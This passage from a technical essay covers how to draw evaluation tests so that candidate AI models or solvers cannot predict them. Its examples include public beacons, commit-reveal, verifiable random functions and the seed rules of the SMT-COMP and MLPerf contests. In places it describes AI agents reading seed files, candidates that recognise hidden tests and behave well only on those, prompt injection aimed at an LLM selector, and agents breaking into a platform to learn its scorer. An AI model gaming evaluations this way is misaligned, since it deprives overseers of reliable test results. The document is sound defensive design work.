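The gains are small because a manipulator rarely holds many final slots. A manipulator with 10% of the stake holds the last slot in one epoch out of ten and the last two in one out of a hundred. Alpturer and Weinberg also examined about 18 months of Ethereum records and found no significant rise in missing blocks at the end of epochs, where manipulation should appear.

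These calculations count every block as equally valuable. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) allows for MEV, the extra profit that validators can make by choosing and ordering transactions. If 40% of the reward for a missed block passes to the next one, a manipulator with 30% of the stake gains about 5%, slightly more than before. If a run of five or more blocks also earns a bonus worth ten blocks, the gain exceeds 10%. The paper presents these reward models as illustrations, since there is little evidence of systematic profits from runs of blocks on Ethereum today.

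A proposer needs only one favourable draw of tests, and passing may be worth far more to it than a few blocks, so the average gain over many epochs is the wrong measure here. If an evaluator takes its seed from RANDAO, a proposer who controls the last slot before the draw raises the ten-fault candidate's chance of escape from 0.35 to 0.57. Controlling the last two slots raises it to 0.82, and the last three to 0.97. The proposer doesn't have to be a validator, because it can pay whoever holds those slots to withhold blocks. Slot assignments are public more than 12 minutes before the epoch ends, which leaves some time to arrange the payment.

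An attack on a single valuable slot is a closer comparison. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) concludes that RANDAO is seriously vulnerable to such attacks, because validators could temporarily collude to carry out a series of manipulations. Their forum post on the same work, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, reports simulations in which a sufficiently powerful attacker could secure almost any future slot.

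Alpturer and colleagues find that lengthening Ethereum's epochs would reduce the gains from manipulation but not eliminate them. They also test a penalty for missed blocks that is highest for the last slot and increases with the number of misses. The penalty for missing only the last slot is eight times the penalty for missing only the slot seven places earlier. For stakes of 5% to 10%, they find penalties large enough to make honest behaviour almost as profitable as the best manipulation. Small validators miss about 1–2% of their slots by accident, but those misses can fall anywhere in the epoch, so they usually bring little or no penalty. An evaluator can't rely on a penalty of this size because it offsets the profit from extra blocks, not the value of passing a test.

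*Unpredictable RANDAO*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, would have a committee produce each contribution with a threshold signature. An attacker with k consecutive slots could then choose from only k + 1 possible values instead of 2^k, which for ten slots is 11 instead of 1,024.

### Language models that grade each other

Commitments can also protect the scoring of tests. Pardasani and Singh tested whether language models grade an answer differently when they know which model wrote it. They collected answers to 58 questions from three models and had seven models grade them, though no model graded its own answers. Half the questions were factual, and half concerned politics or preferences. Each grader scored the same stored answer once without the author's name and once with it.

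Some scores changed considerably when the grading model knew which model had written the answers. On questions about the international dispute over computer chips, Z.AI's GLM 5.1 scored answers by the Indian model Sarvam M 7.00 points higher (p = 0.0249, where p is the probability of a gap this large if the name made no difference). On nine political questions, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored answers by OpenAI's GPT OSS 1.56 points higher (p = 0.0033). Knowing the author had little effect on the factual questions overall.

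The evidence for a general bias is weak. Of the 36 pairings of grader and author across the two broad categories, three have a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for 36 comparisons. Pardasani and Singh call the study a pilot and say larger samples are needed.

One system, built to let outsiders check that grading was blind, records the graders' salted commitments on a blockchain, where a program checks each revealed score against its hash. The system ran on a test ledger.

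Each commitment in the system fixes a score that the grader has already decided. The scores don't need to be random, because nobody combines them into a seed for drawing tests. The record shows that the grader committed before the author's name appeared on the blockchain, but the grader may still have recognised the author from the writing style. A grader that regrets its score after seeing the name could also refuse to open the commitment, so the system needs a rule for missing scores.

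## Leaving the draw to an independent party inside the system

An evaluator can also let an independent party inside the system draw the tests alone. The party waits until the evaluator has frozen the candidate, generates a seed on its own machine, computes the list of 100 tests and passes it to the program that runs them. This requires no outside service or second contributor. But the draw is fair only if the party makes it fairly, and relying parties usually have to trust that it did.

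### What independence requires

The selector needs its own credentials and storage. If an AI coding agent runs under the same user account as the test program, it can read any file the test program can, including one that holds the seed, and it may be able to edit the script that draws the tests. Backups and log files may also contain the seed, and an administrator who can reset the selector's password can act as the selector.

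The selector and the proposer should have no channel between them. The selector needs only the statement S, the size of the pool and the number of tests, so it has no reason to examine the candidate or talk to whoever made it. Some channels are accidental. If the test machine copies all 100 tests into a shared folder before running the first one, the candidate may be able to read the other 99. Information can also flow from the candidate to the selector. A selector that examines the candidate can choose tests that suit it, and if the selector is a language model, the candidate's files can contain instructions addressed to the selector.

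The selector should have no stake in the result. This rules out employees of the proposer and of its competitors. It may also rule out an outside testing firm that hopes the proposer will hire it again.

The selector needs a random generator designed for secrecy. Python's standard generator, the Mersenne Twister, is meant for simulations, and anyone who has seen 624 of its 32-bit outputs in a row can compute all the later ones. A generator seeded from the clock is even easier to predict. A millisecond clock has only 3.6 million values in an hour, so a computer that generates a million test lists a second can try them all in under four seconds. Operating systems supply random bytes suitable for secret keys, and 32 of these bytes make a 256-bit seed.

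### Officials, services and hardware modules

An official can answer questions about a draw and lose their job over a dishonest one, but can also take bribes or give in to threats. Officials should use a random number generator or dice, because people are bad at making up random numbers.

A separate service, such as a small program on its own server, is faster and can log every request. Its weak point is the people who administer it, who work for the proposer if the proposer's company runs the server. The service should make only one draw for each statement S and return the same list if someone asks again. Otherwise, anyone who can send it requests can keep asking until they get a convenient list.

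A hardware module can protect the draw even from the owner of the machine. The usual kind is a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted while a program runs. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) used such environments to test private models on private benchmarks. The model's publisher and the benchmark's owner each encrypt their files for the environment, which decrypts them, runs the tests and releases only the results.

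Running tests inside the protected environment adds little time. In the TRUCE experiments, Llama 2 7B took 0.0535 seconds per test item inside the environment and 0.0530 seconds on an unprotected machine. A method that used cryptography instead of trusted hardware took 12.3 seconds per item and sent about 199,000 gigabytes between the two sides over the whole test. Drawing the tests inside the environment would add almost nothing to the running time. Many of these environments can also sign a statement identifying the program they are running, which lets a relying party check that the published drawing program produced the list of tests.

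The relying party still has to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, especially when they had physical access to it. The machine's owner can also switch it off. If early results suggest a draw that is bad for them, the owner can restart the program to get a new list and blame a crash. The environment therefore needs a count of draws that survives a restart, or outsiders need a record of every start.

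### How contests choose their seeds

Entrants in contests for automated reasoning programs would also benefit from knowing the problems in advance. CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* sets out the 2026 rules of a contest for programs that prove theorems. Entrants deliver their programs by a deadline, and problems are then drawn at random from a public library, using a seed supplied by the competition panel. The organisers release the latest version of the library only after the contest has started, so entrants have not seen its new problems. Organisers can run their own programs only in an unranked demonstration division.

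In CASC, the organiser does not choose the seed. *Competition Organization* describes one organiser and a separate panel of three respected researchers. An older edition of the CASC rules places the draw at the start of the competition, after the entrants' programs are installed.

The draw also follows fixed limits on similar problems. If a category will use 60 problems and the library has three long lists of near-duplicates, at most 60/(3 + 1) = 15 problems can come from each list. The draw favours new problems until they make up half of the category, which makes tuning a program to the old library less useful.

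Anyone with the seed, the library and the selection program could repeat the draw, but CASC's rules do not specify how the panel chooses the seed or whether it makes the seed public. They also let the organiser decide how many problems to use, within limits set by computing time. An organiser who settled that number after seeing the seed could choose between several draws.

SMT-COMP, a similar contest for programs that decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied, leaves its organisers no choice of seed. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, give this formula:

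seed = (sum of the entrants' integers, modulo 2^30) + ⌊100 × opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index⌋

Each entrant supplies an integer with its program, and the organisers' own entries don't count. To these integers the organisers add the index's opening value, with the decimal point removed, from the first trading day on or after a date named in the rules. If the index opened at 20,123.45, they would add 2,012,345. Entrants submit through a public repository, so the last one may see everyone else's integers, but the index value prevents a last-draw attack because nobody knows that value yet.

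In draft rules for a 2019 contest for constraint solvers, XCSP (2019) announced that the random number generator used to select 300 problems per track would start from the seed 2019. Anyone could therefore repeat the selection afterwards, but anyone who could reproduce the other inputs, such as the estimates of each problem's difficulty, could also work it out beforehand.

### MLPerf's seeds

MLPerf Inference compares how fast computer systems run trained AI models. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes its first round, in which 14 organisations submitted more than 600 results and 595 passed automatic audit tests. A program called the load generator sends requests to the system being tested, and the program's seeds determine which inputs it sends and when.

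Companies run the MLPerf benchmark on their own machines, so they need the seeds before they submit. Under the submission rules of May 2024, the chair of the submitters' working group distributes the seeds on a Friday, and code and results are due the following Friday. Some documents, such as descriptions of how a company converted a model's weights, are due the day the seeds are distributed. But a company can still change its code in the week after it learns the seeds.

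The project's instructions for a later round suggest that the organisers had begun to publish the seeds with the code. According to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, companies in the February 2025 round were to use any version of the code since the "5.0 seed release".

MLPerf relies on competitors to catch cheating. Companies must submit their code, and other submitters can file objections to it. The review committee includes representatives of every submitter, who may vote even on their own company's results. MLPerf describes this as a balance of interests and does not try to exclude people with a conflict of interest.

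People who work for submitters can also chair working groups. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists Miro Hodak of the chip maker AMD as a chair of the inference group. He also co-wrote AMD's instructions for repeating its own results, *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026). Nothing here suggests that anyone rigged a seed, and all submitters run the same benchmark. But a chair who chose seeds alone could try several and keep the one that suited their employer's machines. Competitors who inspected the code would not notice, because the code itself could have nothing wrong with it.

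MLPerf's method works well for a speed test in which rivals have the expertise and the motive to examine each other's work. It works less well for a safety test if the proposer is the only company involved, because nobody on the committee would gain from finding a fault.

### When an auditor picks the sample

TRUCE also covers the case where an auditor wants to check the quality of a private benchmark without seeing all of it. Rajore and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

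1. The benchmark's owner publishes a separate commitment to each item.
2. The auditor picks some item numbers at random and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner opens the commitments to those items.
4. The auditor checks each opened item, and approves the benchmark if they are all good.

If only 95% of the items are good, 100 random checks all pass with probability about 0.006. The commitments prevent the owner from replacing a bad item after learning that the auditor picked it.

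The auditor's choice has no such protection. If the auditor tells the owner the 100 numbers in advance, the owner can put good items in those positions and bad ones in the other 900. The commitments would all open correctly and every check would pass. Outsiders could not detect this, because under this procedure they cannot check that the auditor chose the numbers at random.

An owner could also show the auditor a good benchmark and test models on a different one. Rajore and colleagues propose that the owner give the auditor and the model's publisher the same commitment, then prove that the evaluation used the committed items. A trusted execution environment makes this simpler because it can open the commitment and run those items itself.

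REUSE and the agent-improving system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, both described earlier, accept changes proposed by AI models. They use all their hidden tests every time, so no one has to draw tests and there is no seed to protect. The program that holds the tests must still meet the same independence conditions, because an agent that can read its files can learn every test.

### Speed and secrecy during the run

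An internal draw takes a fraction of a second and works on a machine with no internet connection. The speed matters if a system tests many changes in succession, because waiting ten minutes for a beacon round on each of 200 changes would take more than 33 hours.

An in-system party can also keep the selection secret while the candidate runs. A beacon's value is public as soon as it appears, and if the pool is public too, anyone can compute the whole list of tests before the first one starts. If 100 ten-minute tests run one after another, the last starts 16.5 hours after the draw. In the meantime, a proposer who runs the model on its own servers could adapt it to the remaining tests, and a candidate that can read from the network could fetch the beacon value and look up answers.

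The list also helps a candidate model when the evaluator hides tests among ordinary requests to check how the model behaves in normal use. A model that can compute the list can recognise the tests and follow the rules only on those.

A private selector can release one test at a time and publish the full list at the end. The candidate still learns each test when it arrives, so secrecy protects only the tests that have not yet run. Keeping the selection secret matters less if the pool is secret, because the proposer then learns little from a list of item numbers. An evaluator who prefers a beacon can reduce the time each selection is public before its test runs by drawing each test from a new round just beforehand. This is practical with a beacon that publishes every few seconds.

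### Rigged generators and stolen seeds

Eddie Tipton's lottery frauds are the best-known case of an insider rigging a random generator. Tipton was in charge of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for US state lotteries, and he wrote software that several states used to draw winning numbers. He added hidden code that made the software use a seed he could predict, but only if the draw took place on one of three dates a year, on certain weekdays and after a certain time of day. This left a few hundred likely combinations instead of millions, and he and his accomplices bought tickets for them.

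Between 2005 and 2011, Tipton rigged draws in five states, including one for a $16.5 million jackpot. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years. The lottery association had barred its employees from playing, but he got around the rule by having friends and relatives collect the prizes.

A test selector could contain a similar trap. Its program might use a proper generator for most draws but switch to a seed the proposer knows whenever S includes a particular word. Inspectors who tested the program on statements without that word would find nothing wrong, and the published seed would reproduce the published list of tests. Reading the source code helps only if the inspectors also confirm that the selector is running that code. The trap would fail if the seed also depended on a value the insider could not know.

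Even an honest selector's seed can be stolen. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to learn how its scorer worked. The selector should therefore generate the seed only after the freeze, keep it out of configuration files and logs, and store it where no candidate can access it.

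### Language models as random pickers

Evaluators already use AI models to write tests and grade answers, but a model that is simply asked to choose tests at random often makes predictable choices. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and an ordinary random generator then picks one according to those probabilities. If the model puts most of the probability on one test, that test comes up most of the time, however good the generator is.

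*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received each of several such requests 200 times:

| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share in a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 3.8% |
| Coin toss | heads | 85% | 50% |

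When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 instead in 52% of cases. Models from five other families also favoured particular numbers between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

On these figures, copies of a model could often predict each other's picks. Two copies that each pick 42 with probability 0.78 will both pick it 61% of the time (0.78^2), while two fair draws would agree on a number only 1% of the time. If the model chose a second test as it did when told to avoid 42, it would pick 42 and then 37 about 41% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for a fair draw. A proposer could find these frequent picks by giving the same model the same request a few dozen times. If the candidate is itself a copy of the selector, it can do this on its own.

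A proposer may be able to predict the choice without knowing which model makes it, because models tend to favour the same numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined 33 combinations of test condition and instruction-tuned model, meaning a model trained to follow requests. For numbers from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7 in 28 of the 33 combinations. For 1 to 5, it was 3 in 30. The models agreed less on numbers from 1 to 100, where 42 was the most frequent favourite. An earlier study by Coronado-Blázquez, based on 75,600 calls to six models, found that the favourites in that range were 37, 47 and 73.

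Instruction tuning, the training that makes a model useful as an assistant, seems to worsen the bias. In all 15 pairs that *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* could compare, the tuned model was less uniform than the same model before tuning.

The bias also depends on the language of the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for whole numbers from −10 to 10. Kimi-K2.5's answers were nearly uniform in English but collapsed completely in Chinese. Most of the models that kept some variety strongly preferred 3, 7, −3 and −7.

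Models did much better in the same study when asked for a four-digit PIN. Most came close to uniform, and Qwen-3.6 scored 0.99 in both languages on an index where 0 means complete collapse. This suggests that a large range can help, but a four-digit seed is still too short. An even spread over many answers also does not prove that the next one is unpredictable.

An evaluator also cannot infer how randomly a model will pick 100 tests from how randomly it picks one. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested eleven models at standard settings on 15 target distributions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* summarises one of that paper's findings, that asking for many numbers in one answer gives different results from asking for each in a separate call. An evaluator would have to check the exact request it planned to use, and check again whenever the model changed.

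It is better for the model to use a tool than to pick random numbers itself. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that sufficiently powerful models can generate random numbers fairly well with tools, or by working through the steps of a pseudorandom generator in their written reasoning. But models often write code with a fixed seed, as programmers commonly do to make their results repeatable. The model then has to choose the seed itself, which brings back the original bias. If it chooses 42, the generator's output will look random, but anyone can reproduce it in advance.

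The safest arrangement is for a fixed program to take the seed from the operating system and compute the list of tests. A model can start this program and pass on the list, but it shouldn't be able to change the seed, edit the code or run the draw again. The model then has no influence on which tests are chosen, and a simple script could replace it.

### Making a private draw checkable

The selector can keep its draw secret during the run and still let outsiders check it later. The simplest way is to commit to a secret number beforehand:

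1. Before the evaluator freezes the candidate, the selector generates a random 256-bit number r and publishes hash(r).
2. The evaluator freezes the candidate, pool and drawing rule, and publishes S.
3. The selector computes the seed Z = Hash(S || r) and sends the tests to the candidate one at a time.
4. After the last test, the selector publishes r. Anyone can compare it with the commitment, recompute Z and repeat the draw.

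Unlike commit-reveal between two parties, this method uses only one secret number, so the order of the first two steps is essential. A selector who knew S before committing could try thousands of values of r and commit to the one that gave the best draw. If the commitment comes first and S contains the hash of a candidate that the selector could not have known, the selector cannot choose r to get a particular list of tests.

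Each draw needs a new commitment, because r becomes public at the end. A verifiable random function avoids this by using one secret key for many draws. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced such functions in 1999. The key holder can turn any input into a random-looking value and a proof that the value is correct. Nobody else can compute the value before the key holder reveals it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check it, and only one value for each input will pass.

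This example uses the arithmetic of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the secret key is 7, and the hash of S, reduced to this small range, is 5.

- The selector computes 5^7 = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. The seed is Hash(14).
- After the tests, the selector publishes 14 as the proof.
- Anyone can compute 14^3 = 2,744, divide by 33 and get the remainder 5, which matches the hash of S.

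No other number from 0 to 32 leaves a remainder of 5 when cubed and divided by 33, so the selector cannot offer a second seed. Anyone could work out the secret key here, because 33 is easy to factor as 3 × 11. Real keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long that nobody but the selector knows how to factor.

An ordinary digital signature may not be a safe substitute, because some schemes allow many valid signatures on the same message. The signer could produce thousands and choose the one that gives the draw they prefer. drand's signatures avoid this, but they become public as soon as the operators combine them.

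The selector should publish the public key before anyone can know S, for the same reason that a commitment has to come first. The proof then shows that the selector used the key on this exact statement, so the relying party doesn't have to trust that the selector's generator was sound on the day of the draw. The generator still has to be sound when the selector makes the key, because anyone who can guess the secret key can predict every draw.

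Neither method prevents the selector from leaking its key or secret number to the proposer. With either one, the proposer can compute the seed for any statement, including one that the evaluator hasn't published yet, and keep changing the candidate until the draw is favorable. The final proof would be valid and wouldn't reveal the earlier attempts. Mixing in a beacon value that appears after the freeze would prevent this.

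The selector can also refuse to publish the proof, just as a party to commit-reveal can refuse to open its commitment. S should therefore set a deadline for the proof, treat any result without a proof as invalid, and specify who may order a new draw.

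## Choosing a source, or combining several

No study seems to compare a beacon, commit-reveal and an in-system party as ways of choosing tests. Surveys such as *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons* by Choi, Manoj and Bonneau compare beacon protocols with one another. The comparison below is therefore based on how each method works and on the beacons' published schedules.

| | Public beacon | Commit-reveal | In-system party |
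|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The operator (NIST), or enough operators to prevent a colluding majority (drand) | One contributor, if refusing to open brings no advantage | The party and everyone who administers it |
| Who can check the draw later | Anyone | Anyone, if the parties posted their messages in a dated public record | Nobody outside, unless the party committed to its secret or key beforehand |
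| If the source is down | The draw waits, or moves to a substitute named in S | One missing contributor stops the draw, unless the others can recover its number | The draw waits, and a restart may hide a rejected draw |
| Delay after the freeze | Seconds to a minute, plus a safety margin | Seconds between programs, often days between organisations | Under a second |
| Draws per hour | 60 rounds (NIST) or 1,200 (quicknet), each good for any number of draws | Hundreds between programs, less than one between organisations | Thousands |
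| Use without internet access | Only with a relay | Yes, if the parties can reach each other | Yes |
| Secrecy during the run | None if the pool is public | None if the pool is public | Yes, until the party publishes the seed |

A beacon works best when strangers will want to check the draw. A customer who hears about an evaluation two years later can look up the round and repeat the draw without having taken part or knowing anyone who did. The evaluator doesn't have to organise anything, and one round can serve thousands of evaluations.

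Commit-reveal is most useful to the people who take part. A participant who contributes a good random number knows that the others couldn't predict the seed when they committed, even if all of them are dishonest, and no beacon can offer that assurance. Someone who relies on the result without taking part doesn't have this assurance, because the contributors may all have colluded.

An in-system party is faster than the other sources and better at keeping the draw secret. It can draw tests in the middle of an automated process, on a machine with no network connection, and keep the list hidden until the last test has run. The case for it is strongest when only the people who run the system rely on the result.

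### Mixing several sources

An evaluator who doesn't fully trust any one source can hash several random values together:

Z = Hash(S || x₁ || x₂ || x₃)

A cheat can't predict this seed if at least one input is unknown to the cheat and the others were fixed before that input appeared. Suppose x₂ is an honest 256-bit random number, and the cheat had to choose x₁ and x₃ before seeing it. The seed still depends on which of the 2^256 possible values x₂ takes, so it makes no difference how the cheat chose the other two. The evaluator doesn't need to know which input is the honest one.

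The unknown input needs enough possible values. If x₂ is the roll of one die, there are only six possible seeds, however long the other inputs are.

The order in which parties contribute matters just as much. Suppose a beacon has published x₁ and a regulator has published x₂, and the proposer may now send x₃. The hash prevents the proposer from computing the x₃ that gives a desired seed, but the proposer can try different values until one produces a favorable list of tests. Adding more honest inputs wouldn't help if the proposer still contributed last, because it would see those too.

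According to the SAT Competition's *Overview of the competition*, the judges of the 2009 contest, which tests programs that solve logical formulas, planned to combine three seeds, one from each judge. This stops any judge from choosing the combined seed alone, as long as they fix their numbers independently. If they emailed their numbers round in turn, the last judge could try different numbers in private before sending one. Sealed envelopes would be enough to prevent this.

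Commitments are digital sealed envelopes, but a contributor can still refuse to open one. Another solution is to put last a source whose value cannot be adjusted in response to the others. drand is suitable because its operators cannot choose the value of a round. An evaluator could name a NIST pulse and a drand round due one minute later. A dishonest NIST employee would have to publish the pulse before knowing drand's value. A colluding majority of drand's operators would know their own value early, but couldn't change it and wouldn't know NIST's. To predict the seed before the freeze, a cheat would need help from both.

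NIST's beacon format also provides for combining beacons directly. Because each pulse commits to the operator's next random number, two beacons that use the format can both commit before either reveals its number. The evaluator has to save the two commitments and check the revealed numbers against them.

Mixing sources makes delays more likely. If each of three sources delivers on time in 99% of cases, all three deliver on time in only about 97%. A contributor who can block the draw may also get a second draw, so S has to set a rule for each source that covers a missing input.

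### Adding the evaluator's secret to a beacon value

With NIST's generic seed, Hash(S || R), anyone who knows the beacon value R early can compute the draw as soon as they have S. For this reason, NIST suggests a refinement in which S also contains a commitment to a secret value. One way to carry it out is as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a random 256-bit number k and keeps it secret.
2. The evaluator freezes the candidate and the pool and publishes S, which includes hash(k) and names a future round.
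3. When the beacon publishes R, the evaluator computes Z = Hash(S || R || k), draws the tests and runs them.
4. The evaluator publishes k. Anyone can compare it with the commitment, recompute Z and repeat the draw.

A beacon employee who knows R in advance still can't compute the list of tests without k. The evaluator knows k from the start but has to commit to it before R appears, so it can't pick a k that gives a convenient draw. To learn the tests before the freeze, a proposer would need accomplices at both the beacon and the evaluator. With only the evaluator's help, the proposer could learn them once R is public, but by then the evaluator already holds the candidate and the proposer can't change it.

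The refinement also keeps the list secret during the run, because only the evaluator can compute it until k is public. This gives the evaluator the main advantage of a private selector, and outsiders can still check the draw afterwards.

Sometimes the evaluator can't publish the secret even after the run, for instance because it also protects private data. In that case, NIST suggests publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the evaluator used the committed value correctly without revealing it.

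Step 4 is the weak point, because the evaluator can refuse to reveal k if it dislikes the draw, as the last party to open can in commit-reveal. S could require the evaluator to deposit a sealed copy of k with a third party beforehand, to be opened if the evaluator misses the deadline. The third party could then leak k, but a leak alone wouldn't reveal the tests before R is public.

### SMT-COMP's seed

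SMT-COMP, the contest for programs (called solvers) that decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied, has combined its entrants' numbers with a stock index for at least ten years. The 2026 formula from Winterer and colleagues adds the inputs instead of hashing them. The seed is the sum of the entrants' integers, modulo 2^30, plus 100 times the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index. The seed determines which problems the organisers select and how they scramble each problem's text to make it harder for solvers to recognise.

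In 2007, the seed came from the entrants alone. According to SMT-COMP's *Participants*, the seven numbers that counted were 63,432,546, 42, 54,507,995, 21,223, 1,548,658,345, 7,952,367 and 1. Their sum is 1,674,572,519, and the remainder after dividing by 2^30 gave that year's seed, 600,830,695. Under the 2026 formula, an index value of 23,080.83 would add 2,308,083, making the seed 603,138,778.

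The 2007 rule gave the last contributor complete control of the seed if they knew the other numbers. The solver Z3, for example, came with the number 1. If its developers had known the other six numbers and wanted the seed to be 2007, they could have worked out by subtraction that they should submit 472,913,137. Nothing suggests that anyone did this. Entrants uploaded their "magic numbers" with their solvers by 25 June, as *SMT-COMP'07 solver submission now open* (Deters, 2007) instructed, so they may not have seen one another's. But the organisers collected the numbers, and two of the solvers were organisers' own. The rule excluded those two solvers' numbers, but an organiser could still have told a friendly entrant the running total.

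Each part of the present formula blocks a different kind of manipulation:

- The entrants' integers prevent the organisers from knowing the seed while they prepare the selection program, which was due on 1 May in 2026, weeks before the deadline for solvers.
- Leaving out the organisers' integers stops them from steering the sum directly.
- The index value prevents the last entrant from choosing the seed, provided that nobody knows the value when the integers become final.

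The remainder is there for a practical reason. It keeps the sum small enough for the standard random number function that the contest uses.

Timing is therefore crucial. SMT-COMP (2016) asked for integers by 15 May, froze the problem library on 22 May, took final solvers until 29 May, and specified that the index's opening value on 30 May would complete the seed. The exchange was closed that day for Memorial Day. The 2026 rules cover such cases by using the first day the exchange is open on or after the named date.

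In 2016 the seed mattered less because it only controlled the scrambling. From 2015 to 2018, the organisers ran every eligible problem. *The SMT Competition 2015–2018* (Weber, Conchon and colleagues, 2019) explains that this followed a 2013 evaluation, which found that running only a random selection made it significantly harder to identify the best solvers.

SMT-COMP has since returned to sampling to save time. Its 2025 contest used almost ten years of processor time, even though it ran only half the problems in any category with more than 600. For 2026, Winterer and colleagues cut the sample in categories of more than 1,000 problems to 500 plus 10% of the number above 1,000. A category of 40,000 problems would now contribute 4,400 instead of 20,000, so the choice of problems has more influence on the result.

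### How many seeds were plausible the night before

In 2026, entrants could update their submissions until the end of 10 June anywhere on Earth. That was 8 a.m. on 11 June in New York, 90 minutes before the exchange opened. Entrants submitted through a public repository, so on the evening of 10 June anyone could add up the integers submitted so far. If no more arrived, only the index value was still unknown.

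Recent price movements give a rough idea of how many values were plausible. YCharts' *NYSE Composite Index (^NYA)* (2026) shows that the index moved 32 to 316 points from one day's close to the next in early June. If it could have opened anywhere within 316 points of its close on 10 June, there were about 63,000 possible values in steps of 0.01, and as many plausible seeds. That is about 16 bits of unpredictability, compared with 30 bits for all the seeds that the entrants' numbers could produce. It is probably an overestimate, because prices usually move less overnight than over a whole day.

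But there may have been only one plausible seed. In all seven pairs of consecutive trading days that can be compared, YCharts lists an opening value that equals the previous close to the cent. For example, the index closed at 23,381.09 on 9 June, and YCharts gives the same figure as the opening value on 10 June. Google Finance's *NYSE Composite* page fits this pattern, since the day's low on 2 January was exactly the previous close. If the organisers took their value from such a table, it was 23,080.83, which anyone could read after trading ended on 10 June, when entrants still had 16 hours to change their submissions.

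The phrase "opening value" can refer to more than one figure. A settlement rule for index futures, published by the CFTC, the US futures regulator, uses a special calculation from each stock's first price that day, as distinct from the first index value the exchange publishes. The SMT-COMP rules don't specify a calculation or a website, and websites can show different values. In *OT*, a message to a computing mailing list, a user looking for public random numbers complained that two large financial sites often gave different digits for the S&P 500 in January 2011.

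### Whether a predictable index value matters

If all the solvers and integers are final, a small number of plausible seeds does little harm. An entrant who works out 63,000 possible lists on the evening before the draw can no longer change a solver or an integer. A solver could contain the lists and try to identify the right one from the first few problems, but SMT-COMP makes this difficult. After each problem, its software deletes whatever the solver wrote to disk, and the rules forbid solvers to communicate with other machines.

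The integers need to be final, as well as the solvers. The 2026 rules set no separate deadline for the integers, so an entrant could perhaps change its integer in the last update. With 63,000 equally likely index values, this would give the entrant almost no advantage. It could only choose which block of 63,000 neighbouring seeds the result would fall into, and every block contains good and bad draws in almost the same proportions. For a candidate with ten faults in a pool of 1,000, even the best block would raise the chance of a draw of 100 missing all ten from about 35% to only about 36%.

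An entrant who knew the index value, on the other hand, could choose the exact seed. Consider a category with 2,000 problems, of which the contest selects 600, and a solver that handles 80% of them. The standard error of its score is about 1.4 points. The best of a million seeds would raise the score by almost five standard errors, to between 86% and 87%. Because the problem library is public, the entrant could test its solver on every problem beforehand. If it could then check a million lists a second, it would find that seed in about a second.

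Replacing the opening value with that day's closing value would remove this gap, because trading continues for hours after the final deadline. A beacon round shortly after the deadline would do the same without any dispute over prices. Either change would have to fix another flaw in the 2026 timetable. The seed rule uses the index value from a date given in the timetable, but the timetable doesn't give one. The rules let the contest start after the exchange opens on the day after the final deadline, which suggests that the value should come from that day, but an organiser who chose the date later could pick among several seeds.

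The organisers also have some discretion over the other inputs. They may remove problems they consider inappropriate and withdraw a solver if its description is inadequate. If they decided this after the market opened, they could compare the draw with and without that problem or that entrant's integer. Making all these decisions before the final deadline would prevent this.

An attacker could try to move the index by trading. Earlier work had considered only people who try to predict prices, but Landis and Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons from financial data in the presence of an active attacker*, estimate what it would take to manipulate the S&P 100, an index of large US companies. In the attack they study, a slow delay function turns prices into the seed, so the attacker has to compute the results of some possible prices in advance and then push the market to one of them. They conclude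 that even under assumptions generous to the attacker, this would take billions of dollars in capital and lose millions in trading.

The estimate doesn't carry over directly to SMT-COMP, which uses a different index and no delay function. Its seed also changes with every cent, so a small trade may be enough to alter it. But to know which seed the trade would produce, an attacker would have to predict everyone else's trades to the cent, and a solver contest is hardly worth the expense.

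### Which source to use when

An evaluator can usually settle on a method in four steps:

1. If nobody outside the organisation will rely on the result, use an in-system party.
2. If outsiders will rely on it, name a future beacon round in S.
3. If the list of tests has to stay secret during the run, add the evaluator's secret to the beacon value.
4. If one of the parties doesn't trust the beacon, let that party contribute a number too.

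An internal loop that tests 5,000 candidates a day in sequence has about 17 seconds for each one. Waiting six seconds for a quicknet round each time would take more than eight hours a day, while an in-system party adds almost no delay. If the party uses a verifiable random function and registers its public key beforehand, the organisation can check any draw later. If the candidates come from an AI agent on the same machines, the party is independent only if its key and files are kept separate from the agent.

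The loop will let some bad candidates through. Suppose 1,000 of the day's candidates would each fail ten of the 1,000 tests in the pool. About 350 of them will pass a draw of 100 tests. Before the organisation releases a candidate, it should therefore freeze it and run a larger draw from a beacon round. A candidate that would fail ten tests in the pool has only a 5% chance of passing a draw of 258. Customers can check this final draw, which is the one they rely on, without trusting the thousands of private draws before it.

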